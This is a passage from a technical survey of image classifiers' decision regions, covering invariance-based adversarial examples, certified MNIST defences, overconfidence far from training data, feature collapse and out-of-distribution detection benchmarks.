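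This contradicts the simple prediction but doesn't rule out interference as a cause. The effective number of features depends on how evenly the network uses them, not on the angles between their directions. A robust network could use more features and still arrange them so that fewer interfere harmfully. This number also depends on how the autoencoder was trained, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it only for comparisons between networks measured in the same way.

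A more direct test would change the amount of superposition in an image classifier and then measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this. Bereska and colleagues suggest changing the architecture to limit superposition, for example with softmax linear units, a type of activation function. The test would also have to keep ordinary accuracy about the same to isolate the effect of interference.

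## Can an image that people assign to one class lie inside another class's region?

An ordinary adversarial example looks unchanged to people, but the network gives it a new label. The opposite error can also occur. An image changes enough that people would assign it to a different class, but the network's label stays the same. A network that makes this error is too invariant to a change that matters.

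Standard image classifiers will confidently assign the label "goose" to a picture that clearly shows a dog. But such a picture also contains a small perturbation, so the error is hard to separate from ordinary oversensitivity to small changes. The clearest evidence of excessive invariance comes from handwritten digits, where networks built to ignore small changes also ignore changes that turn one digit into another.

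### Level sets and superlevel sets

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, describe a network's regions by its confidence. For a class k and a probability p, they define

level set: L(p, k) = {x : p_k(x) = p}

superlevel set: L⁺(p, k) = {x : p_k(x) ≥ p}

On a map, a level set would be a contour line, and a superlevel set would be all the ground at or above that height. A superlevel set is therefore one of the threshold regions described earlier. If p is more than one half, the superlevel set lies inside the decision region of class k.

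Moving an input at right angles to the gradient of p_k keeps it on the level set, at least for a short distance. In the earlier plane example, the network gives A a probability of about 55% at (2, 1.8) and almost the same at (10, 9.8). An image of 3,072 numbers has 3,071 independent directions of this kind. Many changes along them are harmless, such as a different background, which a good classifier should ignore. The network makes a mistake only if people would assign the changed picture to another class.

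### Swapping an image's content without changing its logits

Most networks discard information on the way to the output, so it is hard to find every change to an image that leaves the output the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by training invertible networks, which lose no information and can run backwards. Such a network F turns an image of d numbers into d outputs. The first K outputs, z_s, are the logits, and the remaining outputs, z_n, do not affect the label.

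The researchers took z_s from one image and z_n from another and ran the network backwards:

x′ = F⁻¹(z_s from image 1, z_n from image 2)

The resulting image has exactly the same logits as image 1, and therefore the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it looks like image 2. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18. A gradient-based version of the attack gave similar results on an ordinary ResNet-152, though the logits matched only approximately.

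Jacobsen and colleagues also used an artificial task in which the true class is never in doubt. The inputs lay on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. It reached 100% accuracy, but the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

They partly blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. Once the logits contain enough information to label the training data, this loss does not train the network to use any other information about the class. In one test, a separate classifier given only the unused outputs z_n was more accurate than the logits.

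As a remedy, they trained a second classifier to predict the class from z_n while the main network learned to prevent this. On MNIST, swapping z_n then changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. They also added a clue to the training images, a single pixel whose position revealed the class, and removed it for testing. The invertible network's error was 57.1% with the standard loss and 34.7% with the new one, a gain of 22 points for the same network design. The paper's reported improvement of up to 38 points compares the new method with a ResNet.

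### From a goose to a terrier

Balasubramanian and colleagues developed a method for ordinary networks, called Level Set Traversal. It starts from a source image s and moves towards a target image t of another class while keeping the network confident in the source's class. At each step, with x as the current image:

1. Compute the difference t − x and the gradient g of the loss for the source's class.
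2. Remove the part of the difference that lies along g, and move x by a small fraction η of what remains: η[(t − x) − ((t − x)·g / ‖g‖²) g].
3. Take a small extra step against g, changing each pixel by at most ε. This restores confidence lost because the level set curves.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than δ below its value at the source. Otherwise, repeat.

The ImageNet experiments used η = 0.01, ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.2, with at most 400 steps. One example started from a photograph of a goose and moved towards one of a Scottish terrier. A standard ResNet-50 classified the image as a goose with high confidence at every step, although the final picture clearly shows a dog.

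The path can bend, but confidence also stays high along the straight line from the source image to the end image. This is a stronger result than the earlier finding that regions are connected. The researchers call the shape star-like because many straight limbs run from one source image towards images of other classes. They suggest that there could be as many limbs as there are images in all the other classes, though they tested only about five random targets for each of 1,000 source images. Confidence drops quickly just past the end image of each limb.

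Standard targeted attacks don't produce such lines. The researchers attacked 1,000 images so that the network gave each one the class of a chosen second image, then measured the network's confidence in that class along the straight line between the two images. The median confidence fell almost to zero along the way.

### How far the regions extend

The researchers measured the space between the limbs by drawing triangles with a source image at one corner and two of its end images at the others, then averaging the confidence in the source's class over 66 points in each triangle. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between the end image and its target, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

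| Network | Confidence at the source | Average along the lines | Average over the triangles | Difference from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard (ImageNet) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (ImageNet) | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S, standard (ImageNet) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial (ImageNet) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.046 |
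| WideResNet, standard (CIFAR-10) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.020 |
| WideResNet, TRADES (CIFAR-10) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.109 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks more invariant. The ResNet-50 results support this, since the average over the triangles rose from 0.56 to 0.83. Part of the rise, but not most of it, could come from end images that stop further short of their targets, because a smaller triangle stays closer to the source. When the researchers stopped the standard ResNet-50 early, the averages were only 0.61 at a difference of 0.019 and 0.70 at a difference of 0.052.

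The evidence from the other networks is weaker. In DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the average over the triangles, roughly in proportion to the lower confidence at the source. On CIFAR-10, the average rose by only 0.03, and the end images were five times further from their targets.

### What the leftover perturbation contributes

The final picture in the goose example is the terrier photograph plus a small leftover perturbation, typically about two of the 255 brightness steps. The network would normally label the photograph without this perturbation as a terrier, so the final picture is also a targeted adversarial example for that photograph.

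Jacobsen and colleagues make this point in general terms. One can produce the same misclassified picture by starting from a goose and making a large change that doesn't affect the network's classification, or by starting from a terrier and making a small change that does.

Such pictures arise easily even in a linear classifier. With ten classes and 3,072 inputs, only nine independent directions affect the differences between logits. A terrier picture can be given the logit gaps of a goose picture by copying the goose's position along those nine directions. If the difference between the two pictures were spread evenly over all directions, this change would be only about 5% as long as the full difference. The gaps would also stay constant along the straight line from the goose to the altered terrier, so a linear classifier has star-like regions too. Its confidence would stay the same throughout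 the triangles, so the drop to 0.56 in the standard ResNet-50 reflects the way that network's level sets bend.

The remaining difference can be even smaller than two brightness steps. Moving 1% of the remaining distance 400 times still leaves 1.8% of the original distance, so part of the measured difference arises because the image has not yet reached its target. With η = 0.05, the average difference fell to 0.004, about one brightness step. The corrective step against the gradient is essential, because without it the average difference was 0.093 and the end images were visibly different from their targets.

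In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the leftover was more than three times as large, and some end images had faint traces of the source. This is expected, because a network that is robust within some radius of a terrier photograph cannot label any picture within that radius "goose". The goose region may still fill more of the space between photographs while staying further from the terrier photograph.

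The same question arises for networks that turn images into embeddings. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) made unnoticeable changes to pictures until their embeddings nearly matched those of unrelated pictures. An unmodified classifier then put each altered picture in the same class as the picture it matched. The small changes produced the match, although Salman and colleagues describe the result as very different inputs sharing a representation.

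### A certified defence that ignores real changes

A certificate can separate the two errors. If a network provably keeps its label within some radius, no small perturbation there can cause a mistake by changing the network's label. If people see the image's class change within that radius, the network is wrong because it is too invariant.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) used this idea against an MNIST defence. The defence had a certified robust accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, an automated search slightly shifted or rotated training images of other digits and found the one closest to the test digit. It then used that image to alter the test digit within the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled samples from both sets.

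| Altered digits at radius 0.4 | Share that most people gave a new label | Network's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Automated (100) | 37% | 60–63% |
| Made by hand (50) | 88% | 12% |

The paper reports 60% agreement on the automated digits in its introduction and 63% in its detailed results. The network still gave 96% of these digits their original label, so it behaved almost exactly as certified. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change within the radius could alter the true class.

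The radius of 0.4 was very large for MNIST, at more than half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues found between different digits. An attacker could therefore turn some pairs of different digits into the same image. But a network can resist most changes of this size by rounding each pixel to black or white, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and a shift of 0.4 doesn't take them past 0.5. A person looking at the altered image can still see the grey strokes that turn a 3 into an 8.

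Undefended networks made this error too, but less often. Among the automatically altered digits that people assigned to a new class, an undefended ResNet-18 gave the new label 33% of the time at a radius of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. A network adversarially trained at 0.3 did so 0% and 16% of the time. These percentages come from only 21 digits at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. In a further test, agreement with people's labels fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained at a radius below 0.1 matched those labels less often than an undefended one.

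### Resisting small changes and noticing meaningful ones

A network should keep its label when a change doesn't affect the class people assign, and switch labels when it does. These two goals conflict when the measure of distance doesn't match what people see. Suppose people classify an input (u, v) only by whether u is positive. At (0.3, 0), changing v by 0.5 doesn't affect the class they assign, but lowering u by 0.4 does. A network that labels (0.3, 0) correctly and keeps that label under all changes up to 0.2 may still switch labels when v changes by 0.5. If it keeps the label under all changes up to 0.5, it mislabels (−0.1, 0).

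A better distance would count changes in u and ignore changes in v. Nobody has such a distance for images. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because it would let one label any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

Excessive invariance can go unnoticed on an ordinary test set because datasets contain clues that are predictive and very robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training to make such clues less useful. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still agreed with them less often than the undefended network did.

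Training on both kinds of example reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*) added 500 digits to the training data, each altered to resemble another class and labelled by ten people. They tested the networks on 100 hand-made digits from the earlier study.

| Training on MNIST | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy on hand-altered digits |
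|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with altered digits added | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training had lowered accuracy on the altered digits. Adding these digits to the training data recovered more than half of the lost accuracy but reduced robustness by ten points. Training on the two kinds of examples one after the other worked less well.

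The same conflict can affect ordinary photographs at the usual attack radius. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the paper's best network, at a radius of 8/255. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 tried to label them. By the paper's criteria, 727 of the images no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same new label, because the picture now seemed to show another class.

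The benchmark counts these answers as errors, so a network scores higher if it keeps the original label despite a change that people notice. Removing the 727 images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study probably missed some cases of excessive invariance, because nobody relabelled the 7,371 attacked images on which the network had kept the original label. The researchers assumed that people would label all of those correctly.

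*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (November 2026) reports a similar drawback outside image classification, in networks that learn to solve problems on graphs. Training one network for invariance reduced how often it wrongly changed an answer, from 2.9% of cases to between 0.5% and 2.0%. But the training also made the network less likely to respond when an added piece of graph did change the correct answer. This effect did not show up in a simpler check that edited only the original part of the graph.

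### Recent tests with large changes

Other recent work looks for large changes to an image that keep the network's label, without targeting another class. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) sets a minimum size for the change, instead of a maximum, and minimises the loss for the original class. Borji (2026) applied this approach to CIFAR-10 in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* and showed the results to five people.

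| ℓ2 size of the change | Network's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% |

At the largest size, people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, while the network was still almost 100% confident. Each size had only 12 to 40 human answers, but the difference is too large to be an accident. The result also shows that decision regions extend much farther in some directions than in others. In Paiton and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network, a boundary lay within 0.25 of almost every image, yet in Borji's network the region extended at least 16 in other directions.

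An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy was just as easy to attack in this way. But most of these pictures turn into coloured noise rather than another object, so they show that a region contains unrecognisable images, not that it contains recognisable images of another class. Borji used small networks and older designs such as ResNet-152, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models.

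Adversarial training seems to help with invariance inside the network. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a real one at a chosen layer. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a 2023 study in which people could rarely recognise metamers made from the deep layers of image classifiers. Adversarial training improved recognition more than any other method tested, though a gap remained. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers matched to several networks at once were easier to recognise, which suggests that much of what each network ignores is specific to that network.

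These results are compatible with those on MNIST. Adversarial training can bring a network's internal features closer to what people see and still force the network to give the same label to every image within a radius that contains two classes.

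## What happens to inputs that belong to none of the classes?

A network trained only on handwritten digits will label a picture of a shirt as a digit, because digits are the only labels it can output. Many such out-of-distribution (or unfamiliar) inputs fall deep inside a decision region, where the network can assign a wrong label with almost complete confidence, so a check for low confidence can miss them. Others fall near a decision boundary, where confidence is low, and can get the same uncertain output as an ambiguous digit. Detectors that examine the network's internal features often do better than confidence checks. But in a 2026 benchmark of new classes that closely resemble known ones, even the best detectors accepted more than half of the images.

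### Regions without an outer edge

Training puts boundaries between the known classes, but nothing in the loss leads the network to put one around them. In the earlier plane example, suppose all the training inputs lie within 3 of the origin. Class A's region is an infinite wedge, so the network labels both (3, 0) and (3,000, 0) as A. Its confidence also grows with distance from the origin. Moving from (2, 1.8) to (100, 90), which lies in the same direction, raises A's probability from 55% to 99.995% and the distance to the nearest boundary from 0.14 to 7.1.

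That example is linear, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that deep networks built from linear layers and ReLUs behave the same way far enough out. Their argument has four steps:

1. A ReLU is linear as long as its input keeps the same sign. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces, or polyhedra, a structure that Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) survey in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. Within each piece, every logit is a linear function plus a constant.
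2. Each piece is convex, so a straight line that leaves it cannot return. A ray from the origin passes through finitely many pieces and then stays in the last one forever.
3. In that last piece, the logit of class k at the point αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest slope v_k · x eventually takes the lead, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax probability of this class therefore tends to 1.

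Suppose two classes have the logits 2α and α along some ray. The gap is α, so the leading class has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−α)), which is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

The result holds for almost every ray. The exceptions are rays along which two classes tie for the largest slope, such as the boundary rays in the plane example. The theorem also requires that no two classes have the same v_k within a piece, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

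The researchers multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident, to see how far out the effect begins. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the resulting inputs are not valid images, because they have pixel values above 1, and the theorem does not cover inputs restricted to a fixed range. But when the researchers cut the values back to the valid range, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a cut-back image are at full brightness, so it looks nothing like a CIFAR-10 photograph.

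Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't solve the problem. A common correction is to divide all the logits by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the network in the example above still reaches 99.995% confidence, but at α = 100 instead of α = 10. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network assigns these inputs high confidence.

Other kinds of classifier avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training inputs. Suppose class A has the logit 4exp(−(x + 1)²) and class B has 4exp(−(x − 1)²). B's probability is 98% at x = 1 but 50.01% at x = 4, where both logits are almost zero. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network's probability for each of K classes approaches 1/K as the input moves away from all the training data.

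### Training the network to be unsure

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower confidence through training. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. In a stronger version, they first changed each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible, then trained on the result. The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

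| Test images | Standard training | Training with noise | Training with attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacked noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Both methods kept the test error about the same and greatly reduced confidence on house numbers, which were in neither network's training data. Neither method changed confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 much more than noise does. A network can therefore learn that noise belongs to no class without learning the boundary of a class such as "cat".

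The stronger method also only postpones the growth in confidence along rays. On CIFAR-10, it raised the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3.

### Feature collapse

Many detectors use the features in the layer before the output instead of the final probabilities. They flag an input if its features are unlike those of the training images. This fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a member of a known class, a problem called feature collapse.

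Suppose the inputs of class A cluster around (−2, 0) and those of class B around (2, 0), and the network computes the single feature h(x, y) = x, which is enough to separate the classes. The input (2, 50) is far from all the training data but has the same feature value as (2, 0), a typical member of B. Any detector that uses only h must give both inputs the same score, because h discards the y-coordinate that distinguishes them.

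van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show this in a trained network. They taught it to separate two round clusters in the plane, then recorded where it put a grid of unrelated points. The network squeezed nearly the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point from an unrelated area landed on top of one of the classes.

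Deep kernel learning places a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data, on a network's features. The training objective includes a penalty, log|K + σ²I|, where K records how similar the features of each pair of training inputs are and σ² is the noise level. The penalty falls as the features become more similar, so training directly rewards feature collapse.

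The proposed remedy is to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower limit prevents different inputs from getting identical features, and the upper limit prevents small changes to the input from having large effects. Networks with residual connections can approximately satisfy both limits. A residual layer outputs x + r(x), and if r changes by at most c times as much as x does, the distance between two outputs is between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance between the inputs. Spectral normalisation limits c by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input.

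With these constraints, van Amersfoort and colleagues raised one method's AUROC from 49.8% to 95.9% in distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A second method's AUROC rose from 87.6% to 95.8%. But the constrained and unconstrained networks also differed in design, so the constraints may not account for the whole gain.

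*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2021) varied network design and spectral normalisation separately. Its detector fits one Gaussian per class to the training features and flags inputs where the sum of the Gaussians is low. On the same task, the detector's AUROC was 89.3% with a VGG network, which has no residual connections, and 96.1% with a wide residual network. Spectral normalisation raised these figures only to 89.6% and 97.9%, so network design mattered more.

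The constraints can make collapse less common among the inputs that matter, but they can't rule it out. The lower limit 1 − c is positive only if c is below 1, but Mukhoti and colleagues allowed each layer to stretch its input up to threefold in their experiments on digits. A strict lower limit is also impossible for a network that turns 3,072 numbers into 640 features, because any continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one maps some different inputs to the same features.

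### Ambiguous or unfamiliar?

A badly written digit may be halfway between a 4 and a 9, so a good classifier should give each a probability of 50%. A picture of a shirt could get the same output if it falls on the boundary between the two digits. Both outputs have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so entropy can't distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one, and neither can any other score based only on these probabilities.

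Most benchmarks don't show this problem because nearly all their familiar images are clear. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built a dataset of ambiguous digits using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. They mixed the codes of two digits and decoded the result to produce images between the two. A group of digit classifiers supplied several plausible labels for each image and helped to filter out unrecognisable images.

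They trained three networks on equal numbers of ordinary and ambiguous digits, then tested whether each could distinguish digits from the clothing pictures in FashionMNIST. The table gives the AUROC.

| Network | Using softmax entropy | Using feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Entropy did about equally well in all three networks, because many clothing pictures had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. Feature density was almost perfect in the third network but worse than entropy in LeNet, where digits and clothes had overlapping features. Density alone can't separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, however, so Mukhoti and colleagues use both measures:

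| Feature density | Softmax entropy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | any value | unfamiliar |
| High | high | familiar but ambiguous |
| High | low | familiar and clear |

Another approach, which Shu and colleagues suggest as a safeguard against attacks, is to train several networks and check whether they disagree. If two networks each give 4 and 9 a probability of 50%, their predictions match, and both treat the digit as ambiguous. If one instead gives 4 a probability of 99% and the other gives 9 a probability of 99%, the average is still 50% each, but the networks have extended their regions differently into a part of the input space without training data. The entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies measures this disagreement. It is 0 in the first case and 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 in the second.

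Mukhoti and colleagues use this measure to prove that a single network's entropy can be misleading. If two inputs have the same average output but the networks disagree more about one of them, at least one network must give that input a lower entropy than the other. That network then appears more certain about the less familiar input.

Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal an input that belongs to none of the classes if every network makes the same mistake. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which gave this approach its common name, "deep ensembles", tested networks on pictures of letters after training them on digits. The networks disagreed about letters that looked unlike any digit, but they agreed strongly on the letter I and some versions of J, which resemble a 1.

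### Training a gap between the two cases

Softmax discards the overall level of a network's logits. For three classes, the logits (5, 5, 5) and (−5, −5, −5) both give each class a probability of 1/3. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, train one network to use this level to distinguish an input that fits all three classes, which can have high logits, from an input that fits none, which can have low logits. Independent sigmoid outputs allow the same distinction.

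Their method treats the exponentiated logits, c_k = exp(f_k(x)), as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, whose mean is the softmax output. If the c_k are equal and large, the distribution concentrates near the point where all classes are equally likely. If they are equal and close to zero, it spreads evenly among the corners, where one class is certain. This resembles an ensemble whose members each confidently predict a different class. The disagreement measure is 0.03 when all three parameters are 10, and 0.84 when they are 0.1.

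An earlier version of this approach used moderately small parameters for unfamiliar inputs, such as (3, 3, 3), for which the measure is 0.10. Nandy and colleagues show that ambiguous inputs ended up looking similar. The earlier loss set a target for the correct class, and where classes overlap in the data, the network split that target among them. The new loss adds the term

−(λ/K) Σ_k sigmoid(f_k(x))

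with a positive λ for familiar training images and a negative λ for unfamiliar ones. This raises the logits of the familiar images and lowers those of the unfamiliar ones, while the rest of the loss controls the probabilities.

In one test, Nandy and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC for detecting images from a third dataset, TinyImageNet, was 68.8% for an ordinary network using its highest softmax probability, 83.8% for the earlier Dirichlet method and 94.5% for their new one. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to give every class equal probability when an image is unfamiliar, reached 89.5%. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset, the new method's lead over outlier exposure was much smaller, at 99.0% against 98.2%.

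They also measured the gap between unfamiliar images and familiar ones that the network misclassified, by fitting bell curves to two uncertainty scores and computing how much the curves differ. The gap grew from 1.8 with the earlier method to 44.5 with the new one for the CIFAR-100 classifier, but only from 1.4 to 2.1 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The new loss is designed to push one of these scores to extreme values, so the larger increase doesn't mean that detection became 25 times better. The method also requires unfamiliar images during training, and its performance may depend on how well they represent the unfamiliar images it is later used on.

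### Using distance to the boundary as a detector

If unfamiliar inputs tend to lie near decision boundaries, distance to the boundary should help to detect them. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, test this in feature space, where the logits are linear. Let z be the features of an input, i its predicted class, and w_k and b_k the output weights and constant of class k. The distance from z to the region of another class k is at least

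D_k = [(w_i − w_k) · z + (b_i − b_k)] / ‖w_i − w_k‖₂

This is the logit gap divided by the norm of the gap's gradient. It can be slightly too small, because a third class may have the highest logit at the nearest point where i and k tie. In the plane example, the formula gives a distance of 2.59 from (2, 1.8) to C's region, but the nearest point of that region is the origin, 2.69 away. Liu and Qin compared the formula with an iterative search in trained networks and found a difference of less than 1.5%.

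Familiar images tended to lie further from the boundaries than unfamiliar ones, but there were many exceptions. For both kinds, images were further from the boundaries when their features were further from the average of all the training features. An unfamiliar image far from this average could therefore be as far from the boundaries as a familiar image closer to it.

The plane example shows why. Moving from (2, 1.8) to (20, 18) multiplies both coordinates by ten, so the distance to the nearest boundary also grows tenfold, from 0.14 to 1.41. Dividing by the distance from the origin gives 0.053 in both cases. Liu and Qin make the same correction in their score, fDBD, which averages D_k over all the other classes and divides the result by the distance from z to the average training features. The table shows the AUROC of each part of the score used alone with an ImageNet classifier.

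| Score | iNaturalist (plants) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the boundaries | 90.5% | 85.6% | 83.1% | 86.8% |
| Distance from the average features | 47.8% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 41.9% |
| Boundary distance divided by distance from the average | 93.7% | 87.0% | 84.3% | 92.1% |

The correction helped most on iNaturalist and Textures. Most unfamiliar images in these two datasets were further from the average features than familiar ones, so their raw boundary distances were misleadingly large.

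The next table compares fDBD with other detectors, with results for each classifier averaged over four unfamiliar datasets. The "accepted" columns show the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet, accepted | ImageNet, AUROC |
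|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 60.8% | 90.1% | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Energy | 44.9% | 91.8% | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| Distance to similar training features | 33.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 85.0% |
| fDBD | 31.1% | 94.2% | 51.2% | 89.3% |

Boundary distance carries information about familiarity, but closeness to a single boundary is not the main signal. The detector worked worst when Liu and Qin used only the nearest boundary, and improved as they averaged over more classes. Adding Scale, a method that rescales the features first, cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted on ImageNet to 20.9%. The energy score, which doesn't measure distance to any boundary, did about as well with the same rescaling, at 20.0%.

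The correction can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In the plane example, (3, 0) and (3,000, 0) get the same score because they lie in the same direction. Liu and Qin prove that familiar features are on average further from the boundary than unfamiliar ones at the same distance from the centre, but they assume that unfamiliar features lie outside the dense core of every class. If feature collapse puts an unfamiliar input inside a core, its boundary distance will look normal.

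### New classes that resemble known ones

A photograph of an animal is easier to tell from a close-up of a fabric than from a photograph of a similar species. OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks, separates these cases. In the version used in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), the classes in SSB-hard and NINCO are closer to ImageNet's, while those in iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are further away.

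*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* and *Don't Replace, Complement*, all from 2026, give results for all five datasets. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold accepting 95% of familiar ones. Rows from different papers are not directly comparable. GEN is a variant of the entropy score, ReAct caps unusually high activations, ViM combines logits with unusual directions in the features, and PLUS adds a signal from a subspace of the features.

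| Detector | Source | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | *Exploiting Local Flatness* | 74.5% | 56.9% | 43.3% | 60.9% | 50.1% |
| ReAct | *Exploiting Local Flatness* | 77.6% | 55.8% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 32.6% |
| ViM | *Exploiting Local Flatness* | 80.4% | 62.3% | 30.7% | 10.5% | 32.8% |
| GEN | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* | 68.6% | 49.1% | 11.7% | 39.7% | 24.5% |
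| GEN with PLUS | *Don't Replace, Complement* | 62.6% | 42.7% | 15.9% | 67.1% | 28.4% |

Every detector accepted most of the SSB-hard images. ViM was by far the best on textures but did worse than the plain softmax probability on both sets of similar classes. How well a detector rejects very different images is therefore a poor guide to how well it rejects similar ones.

The results also depend heavily on the network. The energy score accepted 12.6% of iNaturalist images in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* but 92.2% in *Don't Replace, Complement*. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the energy score accepted 93.2% of images from similar classes, while a score based on distances to the class averages accepted 65.4%.

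A vision-language model, which matches images with text, can also compare an image with a list of names outside the known classes and flag the image if it matches those names better. The added names act as competing classes around the known ones, so the regions of the known classes no longer extend without limit. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) refines the choice of names, but its method still accepted 70.0% of SSB-hard images and 60.9% of NINCO images as known classes.

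Part of a detector's success may come from differences between datasets that are unrelated to the classes, such as how people collected the photographs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking unfamiliar images from ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators examined these using image searches and a language model's descriptions, and found 655 that clearly showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Just over half showed a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or species.

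Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each, including fDBD. The best combination, a network with 7 billion parameters and a score based on distances to the class averages, accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images, with a sampling error of about two points. With a ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 80.2%. Distance-based scores of this kind beat fDBD and the other detectors for six of the eight classifiers, though sometimes by only two or three points. The researchers also tested vision-language models, some with lists of outside names, and no combination accepted fewer than 51%.

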